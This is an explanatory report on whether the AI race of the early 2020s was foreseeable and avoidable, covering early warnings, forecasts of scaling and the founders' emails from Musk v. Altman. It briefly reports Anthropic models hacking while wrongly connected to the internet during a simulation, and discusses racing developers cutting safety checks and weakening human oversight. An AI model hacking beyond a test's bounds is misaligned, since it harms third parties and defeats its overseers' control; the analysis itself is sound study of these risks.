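# Was the AI race of the early 2020s foreseeable and avoidable, and who tried to prevent it?

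## What happened, and what the question asks

The AI race of the early 2020s is the open competition among a handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, to build ever more capable general AI systems. It took shape between 2020 and 2023. Several of these companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. People in the field had warned for years that a race to AGI would be dangerous, and some of them later founded or ran the competing companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers at the laboratories increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. People still disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen or prevented it.

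### The events, 2012 to 2023

- Autumn 2012: Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers.
- January 2014: Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders had set it up in 2010 to build general AI.
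- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, partly as a counterweight to Google.
- July 2019: Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had created a profit-making arm a few months earlier.
- May 2020: OpenAI published its account of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had the year before.
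- 2021: Dario Amodei, formerly head of research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with several former colleagues, having come to think, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Technológiai kamaszkor vége* (2026), that OpenAI's safety protocols were too weak for the speed of its commercial expansion.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational program that anyone could use free of charge.
- February to December 2023: Google announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft a chat version of Bing within a day of each other, Meta released its Llama model to researchers, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day in March, Musk announced a new company called xAI in July, and Google brought out Gemini in December.

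From GPT-3 onwards, the main technical approach is scaling, which means improving models by increasing computing power, data and model size. Most of the expense is in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. The model is a neural network whose internal numbers start out random. The developer feeds it a very large body of text, and at each point the network predicts the next fragment of a word. A procedure compares the prediction with the actual next fragment and adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion fragments in this way. Pretraining gives the model a broad ability to use language, and later training, which is usually cheaper, turns the model into a usable assistant.

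Scaling mattered because a company that believed in it could buy progress rather than wait for a new idea, and so could its rivals. The method was also largely public. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the network design on which GPT-3 rests, in 2017, and the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Still, only a few organisations could afford to be frontier developers, which are companies whose best model is among the most capable in existence.

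### What makes competition a race

In this report, a "race" is competition in which developers speed up, or cut precautions, because they expect rivals to reach more capable AI first. A company is racing, for example, if it shortens a safety test because a rival's release is a month away. The definition depends on the motive, so it excludes ordinary competition, such as releasing a product early because customers want it.

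Speed can reduce safety in fairly mundane ways. Testing delays releases and uses staff and computing power. In The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely calls this a "safety tax" that laboratories must avoid to stay competitive, and he claims that the leading ones skip precautions their own safety teams want. His evidence for the second claim is thin. He cites an OpenAI employee who resigned because he had lost confidence in the company's future conduct, which shows distrust but does not identify any skipped test. Arbel and Tokson write that people under pressure to keep up also hand decisions to AI systems, which act faster than they do, and that this weakens oversight.

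Haste also produces simple mistakes. In 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, an outside contractor told Anthropic's models that they were working in a simulation but left them connected to the real internet, and hacking incidents followed. Amodei says a slower pace would free resources for avoiding such errors.

The value of extra time may depend on when it arrives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower progress now but thinks that the pause some people proposed in 2023 "made little sense". The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a year of delay before 2023 would have produced less technical safety than one in 2026. He runs one of the companies that would have had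 to pause, which is a reason for some caution about his judgment. He also lists public deliberation about how society should use the technology as a use for extra time, and that does not require a powerful model to experiment on.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes the observation that people are racing from the claim that going fast is each party's best selfish move. AI developers are plainly racing, but the claim about incentives could still be false if the technology they are racing to build harms whoever gets it. People commonly argue that winning justifies imposing large risks on others, and that seeking an agreement is pointless because the other side will never stop. Both arguments depend on the claim about incentives. The definition above covers only conduct and expectations, and leaves open whether the racers have judged their own interests correctly.

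### What "foreseeable" and "avoidable" mean

An event is foreseeable if someone could have predicted it from the evidence and arguments available at the time. This is a stricter test than whether the event seems obvious in hindsight, since after ChatGPT almost any earlier remark about competition can seem prophetic. The word also covers three claims that need different evidence.

One prediction is that there would be a race at all. Incentives are enough to support it, because the prize is valuable, several parties are able to pursue it, and arriving early is an advantage. A careful person could have made this argument decades ago without naming any company.

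It was harder to predict who would compete in the race. A forecaster in 2014 might well have named Google, which bought DeepMind that year. But OpenAI did not exist yet, and Anthropic did not exist even when OpenAI published GPT-3. It would have taken luck to predict that a new non-profit would join the race, and that some of its staff would then leave over safety and start a competitor.

Predicting the date is even harder, because it depended on whether scaling would work and on who believed it would. Lovely says the computing power needed to train GPT-2 existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it, but people did not know whether it was worth doing. If that is right, nobody could have predicted the date from hardware progress alone.

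The difference matters because a correct warning can still be of limited use to the people who receive it. A government told that there will be a race, but not when or between whom, has little reason to act this year and nobody in particular to regulate.

The race was avoidable if some actor could have made it markedly later, slower or less competitive. The strongest claim is that it could have been prevented altogether, but someone can reject that and still think it could have been delayed. Lovely comes close to this view. He grants that nobody can rule out AGI over many millennia, but insists that it matters a great deal whether it comes in five, 20 or 100 years. It might also have been possible to make the race less competitive without changing its dates much, through fewer contestants, longer testing, or an agreement among the leading laboratories about what each would hold back.

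The answer depends heavily on what "open to some actor" means, as a dispute in 2026 shows. Amodei argues that companies need at least a waiver from competition law before they can slow down together, since regulators might otherwise treat an agreement as collusion. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replies that laboratories wanting to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, Hindustan Times reports. The same question of whether an actor could act alone applies to every decision between 2012 and 2023. A board could decline an investment by itself, but a truce required other companies to agree.

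### Five positions

Most of those who have taken a side hold one of five views, and several people hold more than one.

One view is that the race was structurally inevitable, so no individual decision mattered much. Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, make the general case in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order, and they cite inventions that two people made independently at almost the same time, such as the telephone. Drago rejects this argument in *Technocalvinism* and summarizes their advice as joining what one cannot beat.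 Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", and TheZvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads that essay as a commitment to racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. Strictly, these are claims about the technology. To conclude that a race was inevitable, one must also assume that several parties would want the technology at once and that none would trust the others to wait.

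Lovely takes the opposite view, that the race came from the choices of a fairly small number of people. "Technology happens because people make it happen," he answers Altman, and he asks why anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable bothers to persuade the rest of us. The online essay *Keep the Future Human* calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". The forum post *The humanity’s biggest mistake* takes a position in between. It treats AGI as bound to come but names Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Musk, Demis Hassabis and Altman, among others, as people who probably brought it forward by years, perhaps by decades. Someone who accepts this can think AGI is inevitable and still think its timetable was avoidable.

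Fewer people openly hold the view that the broad pressures behind the race were foreseen but its particulars were a surprise. *The humanity’s biggest mistake* contains both parts of this view. It lists several long-running trends as unavoidable: researchers' fascination with AGI, gamers' demand for graphics chips that happen to suit neural networks, and the internet's mass of training data. But it also describes AGI as "surprisingly easy to create" once enough data and computing power were poured into a fairly simple network. Amodei's account of his own career is similar, though it concerns risk more than racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls seeing soon after he entered the field in 2014 that AI would bring serious dangers. It took the events of 2026 to convince him that the pace itself had to slow.

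Some critics blame the race on the way people talked about AI. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. They have in mind what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state invests to protect itself, another sees a threat and invests in turn, and each round looks like proof that the contest was real all along. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, traces a change in the laboratories' messages over the preceding two years, from benefits for all humanity to a zero-sum contest between powers. She argues that this framing wins government support at home and gives China a reason to join in. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute argues that the people who warn most loudly of existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone. This is plausible, since an investor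 who hears that AGI could end the world also hears that it may be close and very powerful.

Two groups hold the remaining position, that "race" should not be used as a criticism of what the companies are doing, or should not be used at all. They agree on little else. The Trump administration treats competition as the goal. Arbel and Tokson, who oppose the policy, quote the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", and the defence secretary Pete Hegseth, who wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want. Amodei defends a different sort of competition, a "race to the top" on safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take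 an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else. He regards halting development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop the technology first.

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because they see no finish line in AI. A leader's discoveries also spread to rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. They acknowledge that leads in advanced chip-making machinery and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, but they attribute this to factories and manufacturing skill that no one can copy from a paper. They doubt that AI that improves itself could give one side a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing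 returns. Grace objects that the winner may gain nothing by being first. She pictures rival cities, each hurrying to haul a wooden horse through its own gates before the enemy can do the same, with nobody sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

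## Warnings published before 2022 and how well they predicted events

Published warnings are good evidence of what people could foresee, because they are dated and nobody can revise them afterwards. But they are easy to misread. An author may have expected a race for reasons that turned out to be wrong, or predicted a real danger but expected it to come from a different technology, so it helps to follow each argument before checking its conclusion.

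### Bans and relinquishment, 1993 to 2000

The argument that a ban would be futile is much older than the race. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

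He argued against a ban because each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids the work gives up that advantage while others carry on, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He also thought that rules built into a machine, if strict enough to make it safe, would make it less capable than one without them, and that competition between people would therefore favour the more dangerous design.

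Vinge's argument works well against a ban by one country and less well against a ban by all of them. If every government feared the technology, each would want to stop the others and might accept limits on itself in return. To rule out such an agreement, Vinge needed another premise, such as that governments could not check on one another, but he appealed instead to people's natural competitiveness. He did write that people could still influence the initial conditions, though, as with starting an avalanche, they might not know which small push was the right one.

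Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought people could give up dangerous technologies. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), he worried about intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manufacture of things atom by atom) because their products could copy themselves. Governments had developed 20th-century weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for profit and under competitive pressure. He rejected defensive shields as too slow to build and about as dangerous as the technologies themselves. That left relinquishment, his term for limiting the development of some technologies and the pursuit of some knowledge.

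Bill Joy's main precedent for giving up dangerous technologies was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily. This answers Vinge fairly directly, because if rivals can copy whatever the leader builds, the leader may be safer not building it. The argument only works if rivals could not build the technology on their own, which is doubtful for Google's competitors in 2020.

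Joy also saw why relinquishment would be hard to verify. Inspectors could separate civilian from military nuclear work reasonably well, and they could detect a bomb test by its radioactivity. The new technologies had no such division between civilian and military work, so inspectors would have to look inside companies guarding trade secrets. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre describe a related difficulty between states in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). To prove compliance, a country must allow inspections, which may reveal weaknesses that its rival can exploit. They regard arms control as the exception when nations compete over weapons.

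Joy warned of an arms race over these technologies and thought that "once such a race begins, it's very hard to end it". Critics answered him within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied the subject for years. Acquaintances had already told him that the dangers were well known and that experts had written about them. He complained that they treated awareness of the dangers as enough.

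However, he wrongly expected that individuals and small groups would be able to use these technologies without large facilities or rare materials. Frontier AI has needed data centres, scarce chips and a great deal of money. In this respect the world of 2020 was easier to govern than the one he feared, because a regulator would have had only a few companies to watch.

### Accident, arms control and race dynamics, 2006 to 2014

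The next group of authors wrote about AI alone and had almost no earlier work to draw on. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research organisation in California, contributed a chapter on AI to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works to cite on AI as a global risk. In the printed version, he mentioned one exception to the field's indifference, a section of a standard textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig called for research to begin soon.

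He wrote mainly about accidents. He imagined researchers accumulating methods that worked, without any deep understanding of the combined system, and wrongly believing that the result would be friendly. He noted that neural networks were opaque and that their inventors had not been thinking about long-term safety. In what he called the nightmare scenario, the world would have mature, powerful and public AI techniques that nobody could make safe without redoing three decades of work. The industry did come to rely on opaque networks, and whether it can make them safe is still in dispute.

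Yudkowsky also argued in the chapter that a single well-funded team can speed up a technology, while slowing it down takes a majority of the people involved. Halting it tends to take everybody, which he considered impossible. He also expected a first-mover effect, meaning that the future would depend mainly on whichever AI first became able to improve itself rapidly. It followed that somebody had to build a safe AI before anybody else built a careless one. The warning therefore also gave worried readers a reason to try to build AI themselves.

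Some people who took AI seriously doubted the first-mover effect. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky online about how far AIs could improve themselves. Hanson expected progress to come from many projects that borrowed one another's innovations, so that none would get far ahead. Events since 2020 have favoured Hanson on this point, as several companies have stayed within months of each other.

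In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, took up the problem Vinge had left open. He described a long-running disagreement between writers who wanted regulation to slow AI down and others who replied that competition between countries would defeat such regulation, as it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how the two cases differ, so that the question would not be decided on the nuclear record alone.

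Shulman (2011) then explained how competition would erode safety. Developers can give AI systems more computing power, which lets them work faster than people or run as many copies. This speeds up progress, but people can no longer supervise the work in detail, so the systems must make more decisions themselves, using general methods whose results are harder to predict. Developers might adopt even obviously risky systems to gain an advantage.

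He added that the powers with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risk would be more likely to take the lead. If five countries estimate the danger differently and their average estimate is correct, the country with the lowest estimate will accept the most risk and move fastest. The lead therefore tends to go to whoever most underestimates the danger. The history of the AI companies only partly fits this prediction. The leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic expressed more worry about AI than most of their peers but raced anyway, while Meta, whose chief AI scientist Yann LeCun dismissed the danger, did not take the lead.

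The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought much of this together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that a race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken by another, even if it is mistaken in believing that it has a rival. He said the severity depends on factors such as how many projects compete, how close they are and how much each would mind losing, drawing on a mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). He thought collaboration would reduce haste, allow more safety work, make violent conflict less likely and help spread the benefits.

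Bostrom's practical proposal was an early commitment to the common good. A company could promise to share any profits above some extremely high ceiling, which would cost it little now because it would think such profits improbable. OpenAI's founders made a similar promise the following year, when they set up a non-profit laboratory to benefit humanity, but they also added a competitor to the race. Bostrom's analysis gave reasons to care about both how the benefits are shared and how many groups compete, and promises to share do not reduce the number of competitors.

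### Who would race, and what would make it worse

Several of these authors expected governments to take over. Bostrom thought that a government would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to superintelligence. The online essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* gives governments a decent chance of building AGI first. It argues that militaries would not let such important private research continue indefinitely, and that the American government had a strong record with the Manhattan Project and the space race. It also quotes Sam Altman's opinion that governments, once serious, would probably "out-resource any private company". Instead, private companies raised the money, and they still lead in 2026.

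The founding of OpenAI started a separate debate about publishing. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement inside and outside the AI safety community, where many people feared that secrecy would concentrate power over AGI in a few hands. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) thought openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about source code and scientific results could intensify competition just as advanced AI was arriving.

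A developer that is twelve months ahead can use a safety method that delays it by six months and still finish first. If published research lets rivals cut that lead to three months, it can no longer do both. In *Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a later version of the paper, Bostrom writes that winning might then be incompatible with any safety method that slows development or limits performance. This warning has held up well. OpenAI built on Google's published transformer, and by the time it withheld the design of GPT-4 in 2023, citing both competition and safety, several rivals already knew the general method.

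Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race was itself dangerous. Politicians had begun to describe AI as a contest that one nation would win. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that such talk creates insecurity and makes calm discussion of safety harder, even if no race is under way. It might also start a race in which developers would cut corners on safety. They added that winning could dangerously concentrate power in one group. They wanted researchers and governments to describe AI as a project with shared benefits instead.

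By 2025, their fear had largely come true in Washington, where the Trump administration was set on winning the race. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. But this evidence concerns rivalry between states. The race between companies intensified in late 2022 after a successful product, which geopolitical rhetoric explains much less well.

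In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), Allan Dafoe, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, described a race as one of the main sources of extreme risk. He warned that companies and countries might feel pressure to develop advanced AI quickly at the expense of safety, but did not predict when a race would start or who would compete. The document consists mostly of questions, including what makes a race more intense, how a developer could prove that it was being careful, and what sort of agreement might end the competition. Its accuracy is therefore hard to judge, but the agenda shows that two years before GPT-3, a specialist regarded a race as a serious possibility and had no ready remedy.

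### The doubters

Many able researchers thought these warnings premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep-learning group, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. They had good reasons for doubt, since the best systems of the day recognised images or played games but could not hold a sensible conversation. The field also had a long record of failed promises, which Yudkowsky himself acknowledged, and researchers who were surveyed generally expected human-level AI to be decades away.

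If the doubters made an error, it was treating the race and the arrival of AGI as one question. Expectations are enough to start a race, so Brooks could still be right about AGI even though the race happened.

Other analysts accepted that AI was important but rejected the picture of an arms race. In *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (2018), Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner (later an OpenAI board member) and Jeffrey Ding argued that a gain for America or China was not automatically a loss for the other, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses and the two countries' researchers and companies were closely connected. That was a fair account of 2018, but the connections proved fragile when the American government restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

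Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, objected to the term "arms race" on more technical grounds in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars use the term for rapid, competitive growth in military spending or forces, and AI was a small part of defence budgets. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, had claimed that such a race was well under way, citing the long connection between AI research and defence, and concluded that governments should manage it. Their dispute was partly about terminology. Scharre too worried that militaries would field unsafe systems for fear of falling behind, which is a race in the sense that matters here. Both men were writing about militaries, while the important competition was forming among companies.

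### Forecasts of scaling, 2020 and 2021

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI supplied some evidence that scaling would work, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The loss followed a power law. When they spent computing power efficiently, it fell roughly in proportion to

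C^(−0.05),

where C is the amount of computing power. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplied the loss by about 0.89, a reduction of 11 per cent. That sounds modest, but the relation held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate in advance how much better a larger model would predict text. It could not read off which new abilities would follow.

Soon after OpenAI described GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that much larger models might acquire much more general abilities without being programmed to have them. GPT-3 could already pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which nobody had programmed it to do. The gains from making models larger showed no sign of levelling off, and GPT-3 had cost little compared with what large companies or governments could spend.

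He thought OpenAI was betting on scale the way a start-up bets on a truth that others do not believe. DeepMind, in his view, was committed to assembling intelligence from separate components, somewhat as the brain does, and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, was too concerned with practical results. Both had the resources to pursue scale but lacked the conviction that it would work. This described 2020 well but was soon out of date. DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion adjustable numbers, in December 2021, and Google followed with one of 540 billion in April 2022.

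In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published the most specific forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. It is a year-by-year account of the future, as realistic as he could make it. He predicted that by 2022 OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind would all have large models trained on both images and text, and that people would enjoy chatbots but find them erratic. For 2023 he expected enormous hype and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. ChatGPT appeared less than sixteen months after the forecast, and Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train.

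Kokotajlo made mistakes too. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was beating most human players in an online league by late 2022. He also wrote at length about AI propaganda and censorship dividing the internet into hostile territories, but nothing on that scale has happened.

### The scorecard

The last column compares each text with events up to October 2026. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Some authors predicted one of these races better than the other.

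| Text | Who would race | Over what | When | Why | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Countries and people generally | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Every advance in automation brings an advantage | Competition came; the window is still open |
| Joy, 2000 | Mainly companies | Robotics, genetics, nanotechnology | Intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Profit and competitive pressure | Right about companies; wrong that large facilities would be unnecessary |
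| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Careful and careless builders | The first rapidly self-improving AI | No date | The first mover decides the outcome | Opaque methods prevailed; no project has pulled far ahead |
| Shulman, 2009 and 2011 | Rival powers | Fast or very numerous AI systems | This century | Risky systems bring an advantage | Companies led, several of them under worried leaders |
| *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* | Governments | AGI | No date | National security | Companies led, not governments |
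| Bostrom, 2014 | Any projects that fear one another | Superintelligence | Very uncertain | A huge prize and narrow leads | A good fit for the companies; no nationalisation |
| Bostrom, 2016 | A leader and close followers | Advanced AI | Around its introduction | Publication shrinks the lead | Rivals built on published methods |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018 | Nations above all | Strategic advantage | Rhetoric already present | Race talk breeds insecurity | A good fit for states, a weaker one for companies |
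| Dafoe, 2018 | Companies and countries | Advanced AI | No date | Pressure to be first | Right in kind, without particulars |
| Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, 2018 | Doubted a zero-sum race | AI in general | The present | Shared gains and close ties | Ties weakened, notably from 2022 |
| Scharre, 2021 | Militaries, though not in an arms race | Military AI | The present | Fear of falling behind | The main race formed among companies |
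| Branwen, 2020 | OpenAI; others able but unconvinced | Larger models | After GPT-3 | Money can buy progress | Rivals followed within two years |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | OpenAI, Google, Facebook, DeepMind | Large models and chatbots | 2022 and 2023 | Scaling, hype and paying users | Close on dates and companies; Anthropic missing |

The warnings were most accurate about the general pattern. Most people who expected powerful AI also expected competition for it, and they correctly predicted that fear of rivals would drive that competition. Few of them named the competitors. Those who thought in terms of states missed the importance of companies, so a diplomat preparing for a nuclear-style treaty in 2020 would have been talking to the wrong people.

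The more specific warnings left less time to act. Vinge's left nearly thirty years, but there was no company to approach when he wrote it, while Kokotajlo's named several companies and left little more than a year. Perhaps the most useful time was between 2016 and 2020, when the general argument was available in detail and OpenAI and DeepMind were both saying openly that they wanted to build AGI. Even then, a government would have had to act on a technical prediction that most experts did not share.

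### The hindsight problem

There are two reasons to mark these scores down. The first is hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked volunteers to judge whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Among those told only what the city had known when it decided, 24 per cent thought the precaution necessary, while 57 per cent of those told that a flood had then occurred judged the city negligent. Telling a third group to guard against hindsight made almost no difference. Anyone who reads Bostrom after ChatGPT also knows what happened later, and may give his predictions too much credit as a result.

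The other reason is selection. Suppose a hundred people each make a specific forecast with a 5 per cent chance of coming true. About five will be right by luck, and later readers will quote those five. The forgotten forecasts about AI include some by distinguished people. I. J. Good, the statistician who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century. Vinge quotes him and also repeats a reminder that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

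Readers looking for parallels with later events can also be selective within a single text, noticing the passages that fit and missing the others. Vinge imagines astonished researchers protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters" when their machine woke up. After GPT-3, this sounds much like scaling. But in the same paper he suggests that large computer networks might wake up, and argues that enhancing human intelligence is probably an easier route than AI.

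Joy's warning provides a rough control because he applied the same argument about competition to three technologies. He thought the breakthrough needed for self-copying nanomachines was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not come, so there has been no race to build them. The argument supports a conditional prediction that people will race if the technology begins to work and the prize looks large. It cannot be used to predict which technology will work. The scaling forecasts addressed that question, which makes them more impressive than their late dates suggest.

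Several of the thirteen texts also came from one small community. Bostrom, Armstrong and Dafoe worked at the same Oxford institute, Shulman wrote with Bostrom and Armstrong and worked with Yudkowsky, and Kokotajlo belonged to the same community. They read and corrected one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

The warnings may even have helped to cause the race. If a text persuades a capable reader that AGI is possible, immensely valuable and dangerous in the wrong hands, that reader may decide to build it first. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* advises against popularising the idea of an arms race too openly, in case doing so speeds one up. How far the warnings had this effect depends on what the founders of the laboratories had read and what they told each other at the time.

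## What the founders of the laboratories wrote in private

Musk and Altman both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they founded OpenAI, and Altman recommended it on his blog in February 2015. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and six years later sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had stolen a charity by giving a non-profit laboratory a profit-making arm. Both sides then released private letters that they thought would help them, and outsiders know mainly from these letters what Musk and Altman took from warnings like Bostrom's.

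### The lawsuit and its papers

OpenAI was the first to publish the founders' private emails. In March 2024 it released some in which Musk had urged it to raise far more money (Fortune, 2024), and that December it published a longer selection titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). Musk's lawyers put other correspondence on the court record. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, combines both sets, and Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the trial exhibits.

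Musk and OpenAI each chose what to release. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accuses Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal, but OpenAI made cuts too. In a January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had created an industry body called the Partnership on AI "to steal OpenAI's thunder". The remark appears in the court's copy of the email but not in the version OpenAI published. It is one of the more revealing lines for the history of the race because Brockman interpreted a rival's cooperative gesture as a competitive move.

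The letters are also lopsided. Because the dispute was about a charity's purpose, they contain a great deal about shares and board seats and much less about safety. Most were sent to or from Musk or his staff, and almost none come from inside Google or DeepMind. The founders also avoided putting some matters in writing. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not discuss fundraising or hardware by email. The founders may have discussed options by telephone that the letters never mention.

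The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. After three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. On 18 May Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. California allows three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jurors therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the non-profit's mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal.

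The trial added details, including several letters about Google from OpenAI's first year, but did not much change the picture from the earlier releases. The testimony is weaker evidence than the letters, since every witness by then had a stake in how the past looked. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Musk told the court he had been "a fool" who gave his co-founders free funding for a start-up. He had used nearly the same words in an email of September 2017, so here the testimony matches what he thought at the time. But he also testified that he did not conclude the charity had been stolen until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. That late date suited his case, yet he had already texted Altman "This is a bait and switch" in October 2022.

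### 2015: someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world, and thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

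Altman gave no argument for his claim that AI could not be stopped. He was also writing to a very rich man who already feared Google, so he may have stressed Google partly to win him over. Still, Altman did not need to begin a sales pitch by asking whether the technology should be stopped, which suggests that he took the question seriously.

A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement" and five people in charge. The two had apparently discussed a public letter calling for regulation. Altman suggested holding it back until the laboratory was under way, since he expected more people to support it then. Musk answered, "Agree on all." Neither man mentions the letter again in the emails that *OpenAI Email Archives* collects.

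They did plan some internal safeguards. In October Altman proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might threaten humanity. These checks applied only to release, so a laboratory that kept a dangerous system to itself could obey them and still push its rivals to go faster.

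Musk measured the planned laboratory against Google. According to Field, he wanted to call it Freemind, as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". On 22 November he told Brockman to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Musk promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI, the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

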